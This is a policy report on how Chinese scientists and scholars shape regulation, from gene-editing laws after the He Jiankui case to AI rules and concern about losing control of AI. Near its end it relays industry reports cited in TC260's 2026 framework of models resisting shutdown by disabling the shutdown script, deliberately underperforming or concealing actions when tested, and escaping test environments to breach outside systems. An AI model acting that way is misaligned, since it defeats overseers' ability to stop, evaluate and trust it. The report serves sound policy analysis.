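Legislators added the Civil Code clause in April 2019, a month before the *Nature* article appeared, so the article did not prompt it. The legislature had been revising the code since 2002. The timeline in Zhang's (2020) China Daily article, *Civil code will strengthen research ethics*, does not mention gene editing at the August 2018 reading of the relevant part. *China Set to Tighten Regulations on the Application of Gene Editing*, a *Nature* news report reprinted by Technology Networks, describes the clause as a last-minute addition prompted by the uproar. The clause requires research on human genes and embryos to obey the law, and not to endanger health, violate ethics or harm the public interest. Researchers who break it may have to compensate the people they harm.

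The criminal law was also due for revision. NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China* lists the amendment in the top category of the legislature's five-year plan. The version adopted in December 2020 made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to implant edited or cloned human embryos in a person or an animal. In both cases legislators could add a clause to a bill already in progress. If the scandal had broken a few years later, they might have needed a separate law.

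The He Jiankui case had the least influence on the 2019 regulation on human genetic resources, which cover Chinese people's biological samples and genetic data. The science ministry had already submitted a draft in January 2016. The policy dated back to 1997, when the geneticist Tan Jiazhen wrote to the central government asking it to protect these resources, and two ministries drafted rules in response.

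The Biosecurity Law had its first reading in October 2019 and passed in 2020. It requires biotechnology research to follow ethical principles and penalises people who do prohibited work. But it also deals with invasive species and epidemics, so much of it would probably have been the same without the scandal. The Covid-19 pandemic, which began between the first reading and the vote, gave legislators another reason to pass it.

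Experts had wanted a national ethics committee long before 2018, Zhai told Wang (2019) in *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech*. Ministries had different standards, which left gaps between them. The scandal led a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping to approve a plan for the committee in July 2019. Accounts of when it was set up range from October 2019 to October 2021. The committee did not keep its powers for long. In 2023 the government reclassified it as an academic expert committee, according to BioNews' *China's ethics guidelines*.

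The ethics-review measures of February 2023 are easier to connect to the case and the experts. The National Health Commission, China's health ministry, began revising the 2016 version within a couple of months of He Jiankui's announcement, and Lei advised it on the draft. The new measures cover research on fertilised eggs and embryos and apply to universities as well as hospitals. They also penalise researchers who use one hospital's ethics approval for work at another, as He Jiankui had done. Bioethicists and lawyers had urged the government to include privately funded research, but it did not. Researchers must record their studies in a national database, but no authority has to approve the entry.

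In July 2024 the ethics committee's medical branch issued guidelines calling clinical research on heritable genome editing "irresponsible" and not allowed for now. Such research could go ahead only after scientists had resolved questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad social agreement. Zhai, one of the main authors, said the guidelines were meant to "leave an opening" for it in the future. The 2019 article, which she also helped write, had taken the same approach, so she almost certainly influenced the guidelines.

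### The 2026 regulation

The National Health Commission published a draft regulation on new biomedical technologies in February 2019, three months after the scandal. The final version, the State Council's Order No. 818 (2025), did not take effect until 1 May 2026. It bans clinical research that the state has prohibited or that raises major ethical problems. A hospital that breaks the ban faces a fine of at least 1 million yuan, more than 30 times the old maximum for fertility clinics. The people responsible face fines of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, and the authorities bar them from such research for ten years or for life.

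The penalties are heavy, but the checks before a trial are lighter than officials first proposed. The 2019 draft required government approval for clinical research, and the National Health Commission would have directly overseen the riskiest kinds, including gene editing. Under the final rules, a hospital's own academic and ethics committees approve a trial, and the hospital then has five working days to file it with the commission. Gu, Zheng and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Han Kun, say the change simplifies administrative procedures. Government approval is needed only after the trials, before the technology can be offered to patients. Caixin Global's *China moves to tighten oversight of cutting-edge biomedical therapies* (2026) reported that the commission published draft rules for that stage in April 2026.

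A researcher with forged ethics papers could therefore still start a trial before anyone in government had looked at it. The researcher would face more scrutiny than He Jiankui did, because the commission has to publish details of filed trials, arrange for experts to assess them and stop any with major risks. Only the largest and best-equipped hospitals may run trials, and the commission must reward people who report violations. But Qiu, Lei and Zhai had asked for national approval of every project in advance. The government came closest to this in September 2023, when science ministry rules added a second expert review for certain high-risk research, including some work on AI.

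The long delay probably helped those who wanted lighter rules. By 2025 the scandal was seven years old, gene therapies were reaching patients abroad, and the government wanted a strong biotechnology industry.

### Scandal, foreign criticism and expert advice

Chinese embryo research had drawn foreign criticism at least twice before. *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance* (2023), an essay by Joy Zhang and two co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the government responded. In 2003 Sheng Huizhen, a scientist in Shanghai, created embryos that combined human and rabbit material. She had approval for the work and had promoted public discussion of bioethics, but the authorities quickly banned such research when foreigners objected. By the time Britain endorsed research on hybrid embryos, China had lost its lead.

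In 2015 Huang Junjiu of Sun Yat-sen University edited human embryos to study how to treat an inherited blood disease. The embryos could not have developed into babies. Leading Western scientists condemned the experiment, and two ministries asked Zhai to draft a response. Some people wanted the government to denounce Huang, just as it had abandoned Sheng. Zhai and her colleagues pointed out that he had broken no Chinese or international rule, and the ministries defended him.

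The Huang case is good evidence of expert influence, because other people were pushing the government towards a real alternative. The account comes from researchers who have long worked with the bioethicists involved, but it is specific and modest in its claims. The case also shows that foreign criticism alone did not make China pass laws on embryo editing. The 2003 guidelines were as weak in 2015 as in 2018, and the government left them unchanged.

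The best explanation for why the government acted so fast in 2018 is the combination of living children, obvious violations and anger at home. Domestic and foreign anger can't be completely separated, since He Jiankui announced the births on the eve of an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. Damage to China's reputation probably made leaders more willing to act, but embarrassment abroad has also made officials less willing to let Chinese scientists speak.

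He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and began promoting a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. Chinese scholars tried to arrange open discussions with him, but their institutions feared the censors and refused. Joy Zhang and Lei instead held an online meeting on 11 February 2023 with about 110 participants, at least 70 of them Chinese academics. He Jiankui declined to answer questions. Chinese media challenged him publicly for the first time, and he stopped advertising to patients within 36 hours. A day after the meeting, *Nature* published a report with a headline calling it a publicity stunt. Chinese officials used the report to justify silencing participants and put Lei under heavy pressure.

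Chinese bioethicists, lawyers and scientists condemned He Jiankui's new project in another joint statement and criticised the secrecy around his sentence. They released it at 1:04 a.m. on 5 March, hours before the national legislature opened its annual session, when the government is especially intolerant of dissent. In April, new rules made hearings on research misconduct public by default. Joy Zhang and her co-authors cite the rules as a sign that the government had come to value openness, but the statement did not prompt the rules, because the science ministry had published a draft the previous November.

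The experts had more influence when they worked on drafts. When the government proposed 32 pages of rules on genetic research, scholars from 16 institutions sent back 40 pages of suggested changes, and the final version included several of them. Their advice may also have helped limit the government's reaction to He Jiankui. The government could have banned all editing of human embryos, much as it had stopped Sheng's research, but the criminal offence covers only implantation. Qiu had argued in 2015 for keeping laboratory research legal while prohibiting edited pregnancies. The 2003 guidelines already made that distinction, however, so he and his colleagues were defending existing policy.

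### The Tianjin guidelines and the first coronavirus genome

The Chinese government has been much keener on scientists' proposals that would apply to scientists everywhere. Scholars at Tianjin University drafted a model code of conduct for biologists, which China and Pakistan submitted in 2016 to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that the Soviet Union had secretly violated. In 2021 the university revised the code with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of the world's science academies. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, the three organizations stayed in close contact with the American State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

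Scientists and governance experts from more than 20 countries commented on the drafts, which became ten voluntary principles. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes them as a baseline for codes of conduct. In September 2021, China's ambassador sent the principles to the UN secretary-general on his government's instructions (*Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Wang's *China proposes global code of conduct* reports that a senior Chinese diplomat also presented them at a meeting in Geneva, while China and the United States were arguing over the origins of Covid-19.

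The Tianjin scholars got their text onto an international agenda with their government's help, and Americans and Chinese wrote it together while relations between their countries were bad. But the guidelines required no concessions from the Chinese government. Under them, individual scientists and institutions are expected to behave responsibly, and no state has to open a laboratory or report an outbreak. China could also use them to present itself as a leader in biosecurity while other countries were questioning its record.

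On 3 January 2020, China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the new coronavirus without permission. By 5 January, the virologist Zhang Yongzhen's team at the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center had sequenced the virus from a Wuhan patient's sample, and the centre warned the health authorities that day. On 11 January, Edward Holmes, a colleague in Sydney, phoned Zhang, who was about to fly to Beijing, and asked to release the genome. Zhang agreed, and Holmes put it online.

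The next day Shanghai's health authorities ordered the laboratory to close for "rectification". The timing strongly suggests that they were responding to the release, but the South China Morning Post reported in February that they had given no reason. On the day of the closure, the government shared official sequences of the virus with the World Health Organization. State laboratories had sequenced it more than a week earlier, and Zhang Yongzhen's decision may have led the government to share the sequences, or to share them sooner.

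Zhang Yongzhen had first warned the government from the inside, but his warning did not lead it to tell the public. Publishing the genome worked because it didn't depend on anyone else's agreement. Moderna and American government scientists used the published genome to settle on the sequence for their vaccine by 13 January, and closing a laboratory in Shanghai could not take the data back. Most policy advice, by contrast, has no effect until officials act on it. In the spring of 2024, after the centre had moved to evict his team, Zhang slept outside the laboratory in protest for several days before he could go back to work.

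## How Chinese AI researchers reach policymakers

A Chinese AI researcher who wants a new safety rule needs officials to write and enforce it, whereas Zhang Yongzhen could publish the coronavirus genome without anyone's agreement. Outsiders have more room to influence officials on AI than on most subjects. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) found the debate over AI rules unusually lively by Chinese standards, because the questions were technical and new and ministries had not spent decades defending their positions. Xi Jinping had set general aims, but state media had not described him as directing the details.

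### Internal reports and Politburo lectures

An internal report, or *neican*, is a memo for officials with restricted circulation. A leader who receives one may ignore it, circle their own name to show they have read it, or write an instruction telling a ministry to act, as Deng Xiaoping did with the letter that started the 863 Programme. Qiao-Franco and van Beek's survey of how experts take part in AI policy, in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (2025), lists written instructions as one way experts reach the ministries that draft the rules, but gives no AI example. No AI rule has a public paper trail like the 863 letter's.

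Secrecy makes this the hardest channel to judge. Institutes like to announce that a leader has commented on their work, and many universities count such a comment as a research achievement, so authors have a reason to exaggerate. They usually can't publish the memo or the comment, which would show whether the leader ordered a new policy or just wrote that the matter deserved attention. Ministries also commission research reports from universities, which guarantees the author a reader, but the ministry chooses the question.

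The most prestigious venue is a Politburo study session, where an invited expert lectures China's top leaders on one subject. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured on AI in October 2018. At that session Xi said China should study and prevent AI's potential risks and keep the technology "safe, reliable and controllable". Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the next AI lecture in April 2025. There, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

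The government publishes Xi's remarks but not the lectures, so outsiders can't tell whether either scientist raised the risks that Xi mentioned. Gao co-authored a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks), but it appeared in 2021, three years after his lecture. The leaders choose the subject and the speaker, so an invitation shows that AI was already on their agenda. Other researchers probably benefit mainly after a lecture, because they can present the safety rules they propose as carrying out Xi's words.

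### Committees, ministry institutes and standards

Most expert advice goes to ministries. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee on AI governance, with members from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and government think tanks. That June the committee issued eight principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. In 2021 it added ethical norms under which people should keep control of AI and bear final responsibility for it. Neither document was binding. The ministry did not co-sign the binding rules on algorithms that other agencies issued in 2021 and 2022, so the committee was advising a ministry that had little say over those rules.

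Some researchers work inside a ministry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT, the industry ministry that ordered Green Dam. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese bodies that work on similar problems to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng. The platform checks models for bias and violent content, but also for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may reflect worries about loss of control. In November 2025 CAICT reported on 15 code-writing models and rated two as high risk.

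Companies take part in Fangsheng partly because a good score helps them sell their products. CAICT belongs to a ministry that promotes the industry and, according to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, generally favours lighter regulation. CAICT's engineers can easily propose a new test, but the ministry would probably resist a proposal to hold back models that fail.

Technical standards are less visible than laws, but they can decide what a company has to do. A committee called TC260 writes China's cybersecurity standards, and its members include academics and people from companies such as Tencent and iFlytek. In October 2023 a draft standard for chatbots required acceptable answers to more than 90% of prompts on sensitive subjects such as politics and race. An early draft also mentioned long-term risks, including AI that deceives people or helps to make biological weapons. When TC260 began turning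 the document into a more authoritative national standard, the first draft of that standard left those risks out.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a standard with *anquan* in its title may deal mostly with politically unwelcome content. The national standard China issued in April 2025 lists 31 risks, from banned content and discrimination to unreliable service.

### Delegates, company pledges and the press

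Every March the national legislature and a separate advisory body meet in Beijing, and their members can submit proposals. Delegates to the legislature can put a subject on record this way but have little power to move it forward. They submitted 268 bills in 2025, all of which went to committees. Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* lists an AI law among the recurring proposals on which the committees reported no meaningful progress. At the 2026 session, according to 钟's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), Li Shiliang, who heads Sichuan province's lawyers' association, proposed "steadily" advancing AI legislation, which was close to what the government already said it was doing.

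Companies can also adopt safety measures that no rule requires. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed commitments drawn up through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which CAICT leads. They promised to test models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by trying to make them misbehave. Five more companies joined an updated version in July 2025, at a session that the China AI Safety and Development Association convened. But the pledges are voluntary, and outsiders can check little of what the companies do. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results.

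Researchers can reach a wider audience through conferences and newspapers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, held AI safety forums at its 2023 and 2024 conferences, with foreign speakers such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Such forums can interest other scientists in a problem, but speaking at one does not mean a researcher persuaded any official.

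An article can reach officials directly if the right newspaper prints it. In 2026 Professor Zou Zugeng wrote about AI and the law in *Guangming Daily*, the party's newspaper for intellectuals, and the party journal *Qiushi* reprinted the article (Cowhig 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*). But editors at such papers choose arguments that the party can accept. According to Sheehan, articles in state media sometimes prepare the ground for a policy and sometimes explain an existing one. An expert's article that appears just before a new rule may therefore be part of its announcement.

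### Ideas and authority from abroad

Chinese experts meet foreign colleagues more often than Chinese officials do, which can make them more useful to policymakers. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, served on the 24-member group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which member states adopted in 2021. Experts who have sat on such groups, or joined the international dialogues on AI safety, can tell a ministry what other governments are planning. They can also present a proposal as a way to keep up with other countries, which sounds less like criticism.

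Foreign warnings can serve the same purpose. A CAICT report on testing prominently cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Canada-based AI pioneer, on the danger of AI taking over. Zhong Yiming's October 2026 article on AI legislation, in the prosecutors' newspaper, began with OpenAI's decision that August to slow the expansion of its models. Foreign attention can also hurt an adviser, as the *Nature* headline hurt the bioethicist Lei Ruipeng.

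Open letters against a settled policy, such as the demographers' 2012 letter on the one-child policy, are rare. The scientists who signed the 2018 statement on gene-edited babies took less risk, because they were condemning a man officials were about to investigate. The joint statements on AI risk that prominent Chinese researchers sign with foreigners mostly call on all governments to act and do not criticize a decision Beijing has made.

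Officials do not always publish who sits on their drafting groups, and they do not name the lead office in the finished regulation. Some scholars publicize their role, but they are not necessarily the most influential.

### The rules on algorithms and deepfakes

Outsiders can still learn a good deal by working backwards from a finished rule. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) does this for two sets of government rules. The first, finalised in December 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, which decide what each user sees in an app. The second, finalised in November 2022, covers "deep synthesis", meaning text, pictures, sound and video that AI generates or alters.

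Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel with four layers. A real-world event creates a problem. The party's ideology and Xi's priorities determine how officials understand the problem. In the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, companies and think tanks argue over solutions, and the bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into rules. Proposals can move back and forth between the layers, so the funnel is a way of sorting influences, not a fixed procedure.

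The rules on recommendation algorithms began with a news app called Toutiao. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. Within weeks, the party newspaper *People's Daily* answered that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary. In 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, made app stores remove Toutiao for three weeks. Deepfakes became an issue in February 2019, when a video that swapped one actress's face for another's spread across the Chinese internet.

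In early 2019 the CAC asked the industry alliance to study both technologies. The alliance set up a committee under CAICT. The committee brought together engineers, academics and companies, and drafted pledges, tests and technical requirements. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee included both subjects in a five-year legal programme. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting them included, so the most effective policy entrepreneur in this case was a regulator.

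The CAC knew how to control online content but had fewer people who understood the technical and legal details of AI. It relied on outside experts, who can number more than 100 for a single regulation. Some comment on drafts, and others write passages. Each draft circulated within the CAC and then among other ministries. The CAC then published it for comment and consulted the ministries again. The final texts combined wording and ideas from many sources.

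| What the final rules contain | Probable origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must "actively transmit positive energy" and adjust lists of popular topics by hand | CAC content rules of 2019, after the attacks on Toutiao | Strong: the earlier rules made similar demands |
| Users can turn recommendations off | The alliance's draft pledge and the 2019 rules, which mentioned users' right to choose | Moderate: the idea was also common abroad |
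| Platforms must protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns | A magazine article that drew on sociologists' research | Strong: advisers on the draft named the article |
| Companies may not use algorithms to compete unfairly | The market regulator | Fairly strong: the clause appeared when the regulator became a co-signatory |
| Companies must register certain algorithms | A Chinese legal scholar, New York City or earlier Chinese registries | Unclear |
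| The term "deep synthesis" | Tencent's research institute | Strong for the term, unknown for how it reached the CAC |

The clause on workers is the best example of outsiders adding something the regulator had not planned. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", which described how the algorithms of two food delivery companies set such short deadlines that riders ran red lights to meet them. The reporting drew on years of surveys by sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The article caused a public outcry, and state media joined the criticism. In July 2021 seven agencies told delivery platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set deadlines. The CAC's draft rules followed in August, and the final version kept the workers' protections as Article 20.

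Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for the clause. An engineering manager at one of the companies told him that changing the algorithm became a top priority. Meituan, one of the two companies, said in its official filing that it calculated four delivery times and gave riders the longest. So the research affected the policy agenda, the text of the rules and, to some extent, the companies' conduct, although anecdotal evidence suggests that the riders' work is still gruelling. By contrast, when delivery workers organised themselves, police often detained strike leaders, and they arrested a prominent organiser early in 2021.

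Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and has film and games businesses, had a commercial reason to influence the second set of rules. In May 2020 its research institute published a report that called "deepfake" an unscientific and stigmatising name for AI-generated content and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. That term had never appeared in Chinese state media. The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term in its title. Because the term was so unusual, its adoption is good evidence of Tencent's influence, though outsiders don't know whether the company lobbied for it or officials simply picked it up.

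The change may have hurt Tencent. To show how useful the technology was, its researchers had written about far more than face-swapping, and the final rules also covered AI-written text and image enhancement. The CAC may have planned rules this broad anyway.

The registry's origins are the least certain. A legal scholar, Liu Deliang, called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, another expert cited New York City's new directory of the algorithms its agencies used. But the Chinese state had long kept registers of things such as books and building projects, and the CAC had created one for blockchain services in 2019. It might well have created one for algorithms without any expert's suggestion.

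China's registry covers companies' algorithms, whereas New York's directory covers the city government's own. China's rules as a whole likewise give citizens real protection from companies but not from the party-state. After chatbots became popular in 2023, regulators began accepting registrations only once they thought the model was safe enough, which made the registry work more like a licensing system.

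### The unfinished AI law

Scholars have had much less success with a national AI law, although they have written full drafts of one. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a law to submit to the legislature. By August Chinese scholars had written a draft, and foreign specialists were analysing it in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a second version of its model law in March 2024, and scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law led another draft.

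The academy's second version would have put risky uses of AI on a "negative list" and regulated everything else lightly. According to Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University, one of its drafters, the group took its risk tiers partly from the European Union's AI Act. It based its liability rules on recent decisions by the Guangzhou Internet Court, so that a company that met its duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, would not share the developer's liability.

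In its plans for 2023 and 2024, the State Council promised to send a draft AI law to the legislature, but more pressing economic problems took priority. The plans for 2026 were vaguer. The State Council promised faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, while the legislature said only that the relevant bodies should do research and drafting, and that it would schedule a reading depending on circumstances, according to Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026).

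A law is much harder to pass than the CAC's rules were. The CAC could draft its own text and needed only a few co-signatories, but a law has to go through the State Council and the legislature, and every ministry with an interest in AI can argue over it. The CAC favours tighter control, while the science and industry ministries favour looser control. The scandals over Toutiao and the delivery riders concerned particular products, so officials could respond with targeted rules.

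The experts also disagreed with each other. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the same academy that produced the model law, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China should keep making rules for separate areas and pass a general law when the time was right. He argued that a law covering everything might be too vague to be useful. Zhi's position matches the government's, so it's hard to tell whether he was advising officials or explaining their decision.

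In October 2026 scholars at Zhejiang University published a new draft AI law that addressed companies' complaints about duplicated paperwork, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). Courts and local governments have filled some of the gaps in the law. The Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes in September 2026, and 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local AI laws as trials for national rules. The legislature added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, when it was already revising that law.

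Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 an official of the national planning commission again promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation. Three days later, according to People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest lawsuits and activities in Antarctica, and ratified the agreement setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization. It did not adopt an AI law. In March its chairman had promised the corruption and lawsuit laws for that year, but only further research on AI. The government has not published a draft AI law of its own, so outsiders cannot yet check which of the scholars' clauses, if any, it has kept.

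## The risk of losing control of AI in Chinese policy, 2017 to 2026

None of the scholars' drafts of an AI law has passed, but Chinese researchers' concern that advanced AI might escape human control has reached official documents and a speech by Xi Jinping. The documents are public and dated, so outsiders can follow this idea more closely than most expert advice in China. So far it has changed very little about what AI companies must do.

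### How scientists' concern became an official phrase

In 2017 the State Council's national AI plan called for technology that was "safe, reliable and controllable", and Xi used the same words at the 2018 Politburo study session. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" often means that China does not depend on foreign suppliers who could cut it off, so the phrase doesn't show that anyone in the leadership was thinking about machines that resist their operators. Chinese texts use a different word, *shikong* (loss of control), for AI that humans can no longer control.

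A few scientists were already thinking about such machines. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang Tiejun, who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, as early as 2015. The essay describes the views of Huang and two other scientists as broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, dates the concern among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s at the latest.

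The risk of losing control of AI entered an official text in 2021, when the science ministry's expert committee issued ethical norms calling on people to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University who advises the State Council, chaired the committee. Regulators writing binding rules at the time cared mostly about content. The generative AI regulation of July 2023 required companies to assess their services, chiefly to keep them from producing politically sensitive material.

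In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed it, as did other Chinese academics and business leaders. They took little political risk, since the statement contained no demand specific to Beijing. According to Singer and colleagues, signatures by prominent Chinese figures on such statements helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy in China.

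That November Britain invited China to a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park, despite objections. China signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Chinese leaders' language about control predated the summit. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched a few weeks earlier, had already called for AI to remain under human control. The summit did give Chinese experts a practical model to copy, the government AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced there.

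In July 2024 the party's Central Committee promised an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" at its Third Plenum, a meeting that set out economic and social plans for the next five years. The promise appeared among public safety matters such as epidemics. An interviewee told China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, that no document at this level had previously used "AI safety" in this sense, rather than to mean safe content.

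The decision did not specify the risks. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", but a senior official from Jiangsu province wrote in *People's Daily* that the system should include research on frontier safety technology and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) concluded the following month that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

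### The making of CnAISDA

Four people did much of the work to create a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is the only Turing Award winner in China, and Xi had sent him a public letter of praise. Yao told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that people were creating "a new species" far more powerful than themselves and would be eliminated if they did nothing. Xue Lan brought his contacts in the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, runs a security research centre at Tsinghua and in 2019 led the drafting of AI principles that included safety and controllability. Zeng Yi had briefed the UN Security Council on AI and sat on the UN's advisory body.

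At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the US-based researcher Max Tegmark raised AI safety, and said they would like a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations with a similar name on it. By then others also wanted to fill that role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and several websites claimed to represent the Chinese institute, but months passed without an official decision.

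In February 2025, a coalition called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its first public appearance, beside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also belongs to the industry ministry and had little record in AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to speak for development. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the coalition let the government promote several important voices without choosing between competing institutions.

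CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. Its members' proposals in Paris included early warnings about AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The word "safety" comes before "development" in CnAISDA's English name but after it in the Chinese name.

Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its website was only in English, and its telephone number and address belonged to Tsinghua. Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and about £50 million a year, and tested companies' models itself. CnAISDA had no duty to test models. Several of its members test them, but they did so before it existed and still choose what to test.

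Fu Ying wrote that the association had government support but did not say which part of the government gave it. Singer and colleagues think it may have been the national planning commission, and that the government backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions. If so, the association's founders succeeded in the same way as the people who wrote the Tianjin biosecurity guidelines, by offering the state a respected place abroad while asking it to give up almost nothing.

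### From a distant possibility to a reported fault

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published three versions of an AI safety framework under the CAC's guidance, each with different wording on loss of control.

In the September 2024 version, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources by itself, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power, and so competed with humans for control. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) lists this as a risk of AI becoming uncontrollable "in the future", next to the danger of upsetting the traditional social order. TC260 sorted risks by type and did not rank them by severity, so the document did not indicate whether an AI takeover deserved more attention than, for example, a biased hiring program.

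In September 2025 TC260 added to its framework that loss of control might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters comparison of the texts. Such a leap would leave regulators little time to respond to warning signs. The committee also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website and said the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability.

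In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) read the 2025 text as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understood the risks. They noted growing concern about loss of control and about abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, describes some of this behaviour as having already happened. A boxed passage cites industry reports that some models had refused to stop when users told them to, and had changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish a task. According to these reports, other models had noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, and some had escaped from a test environment and broken into real outside systems to improve their scores.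 The framework groups such behaviour with made-up answers as a present fault of AI models, and still lists escape from human control as a wider danger to society. In the preface, the committee asks whether AI that improves itself could advance faster than people can foresee or control.

The committee also added an appendix on managing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. But it calls innovation and development the first priority. The word *anquan* also still has a broad meaning. For example, the 2026 framework lists the risk that "individual countries" might use export controls to cut off China's supply of chips and software.

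| Date | Official text | What it contains on human control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms, science ministry's committee | AI must always be under human control | Voluntary |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | A future system for supervising AI safety, with the risks unspecified | Party policy |
| September 2024 | Safety framework 1.0 | Future AI might seek power and compete with people for control | Voluntary |
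| September 2025 | Safety framework 2.0 | The same danger after a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing it becomes a principle | Voluntary |
| May 2026 | Joint guidelines on AI agents | Developers should improve their ability to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour | Official guidance |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should always remain under human control | Political direction |
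| September 2026 | Safety framework 3.0 | Some models have already resisted shutdown and deceived testers | Voluntary |

The May 2026 guidelines come closest to specifying what companies should build. The CAC and other agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of agents, alongside data poisoning and software flaws, and said users should make the final decision about what an agent does. Loss of control here covers far more than an AI takeover, including an agent that deletes the wrong files. A TC260 report on agents has a similar emphasis. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, it deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems, but also includes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI is a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety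 and wants the Chinese government to do more about it.

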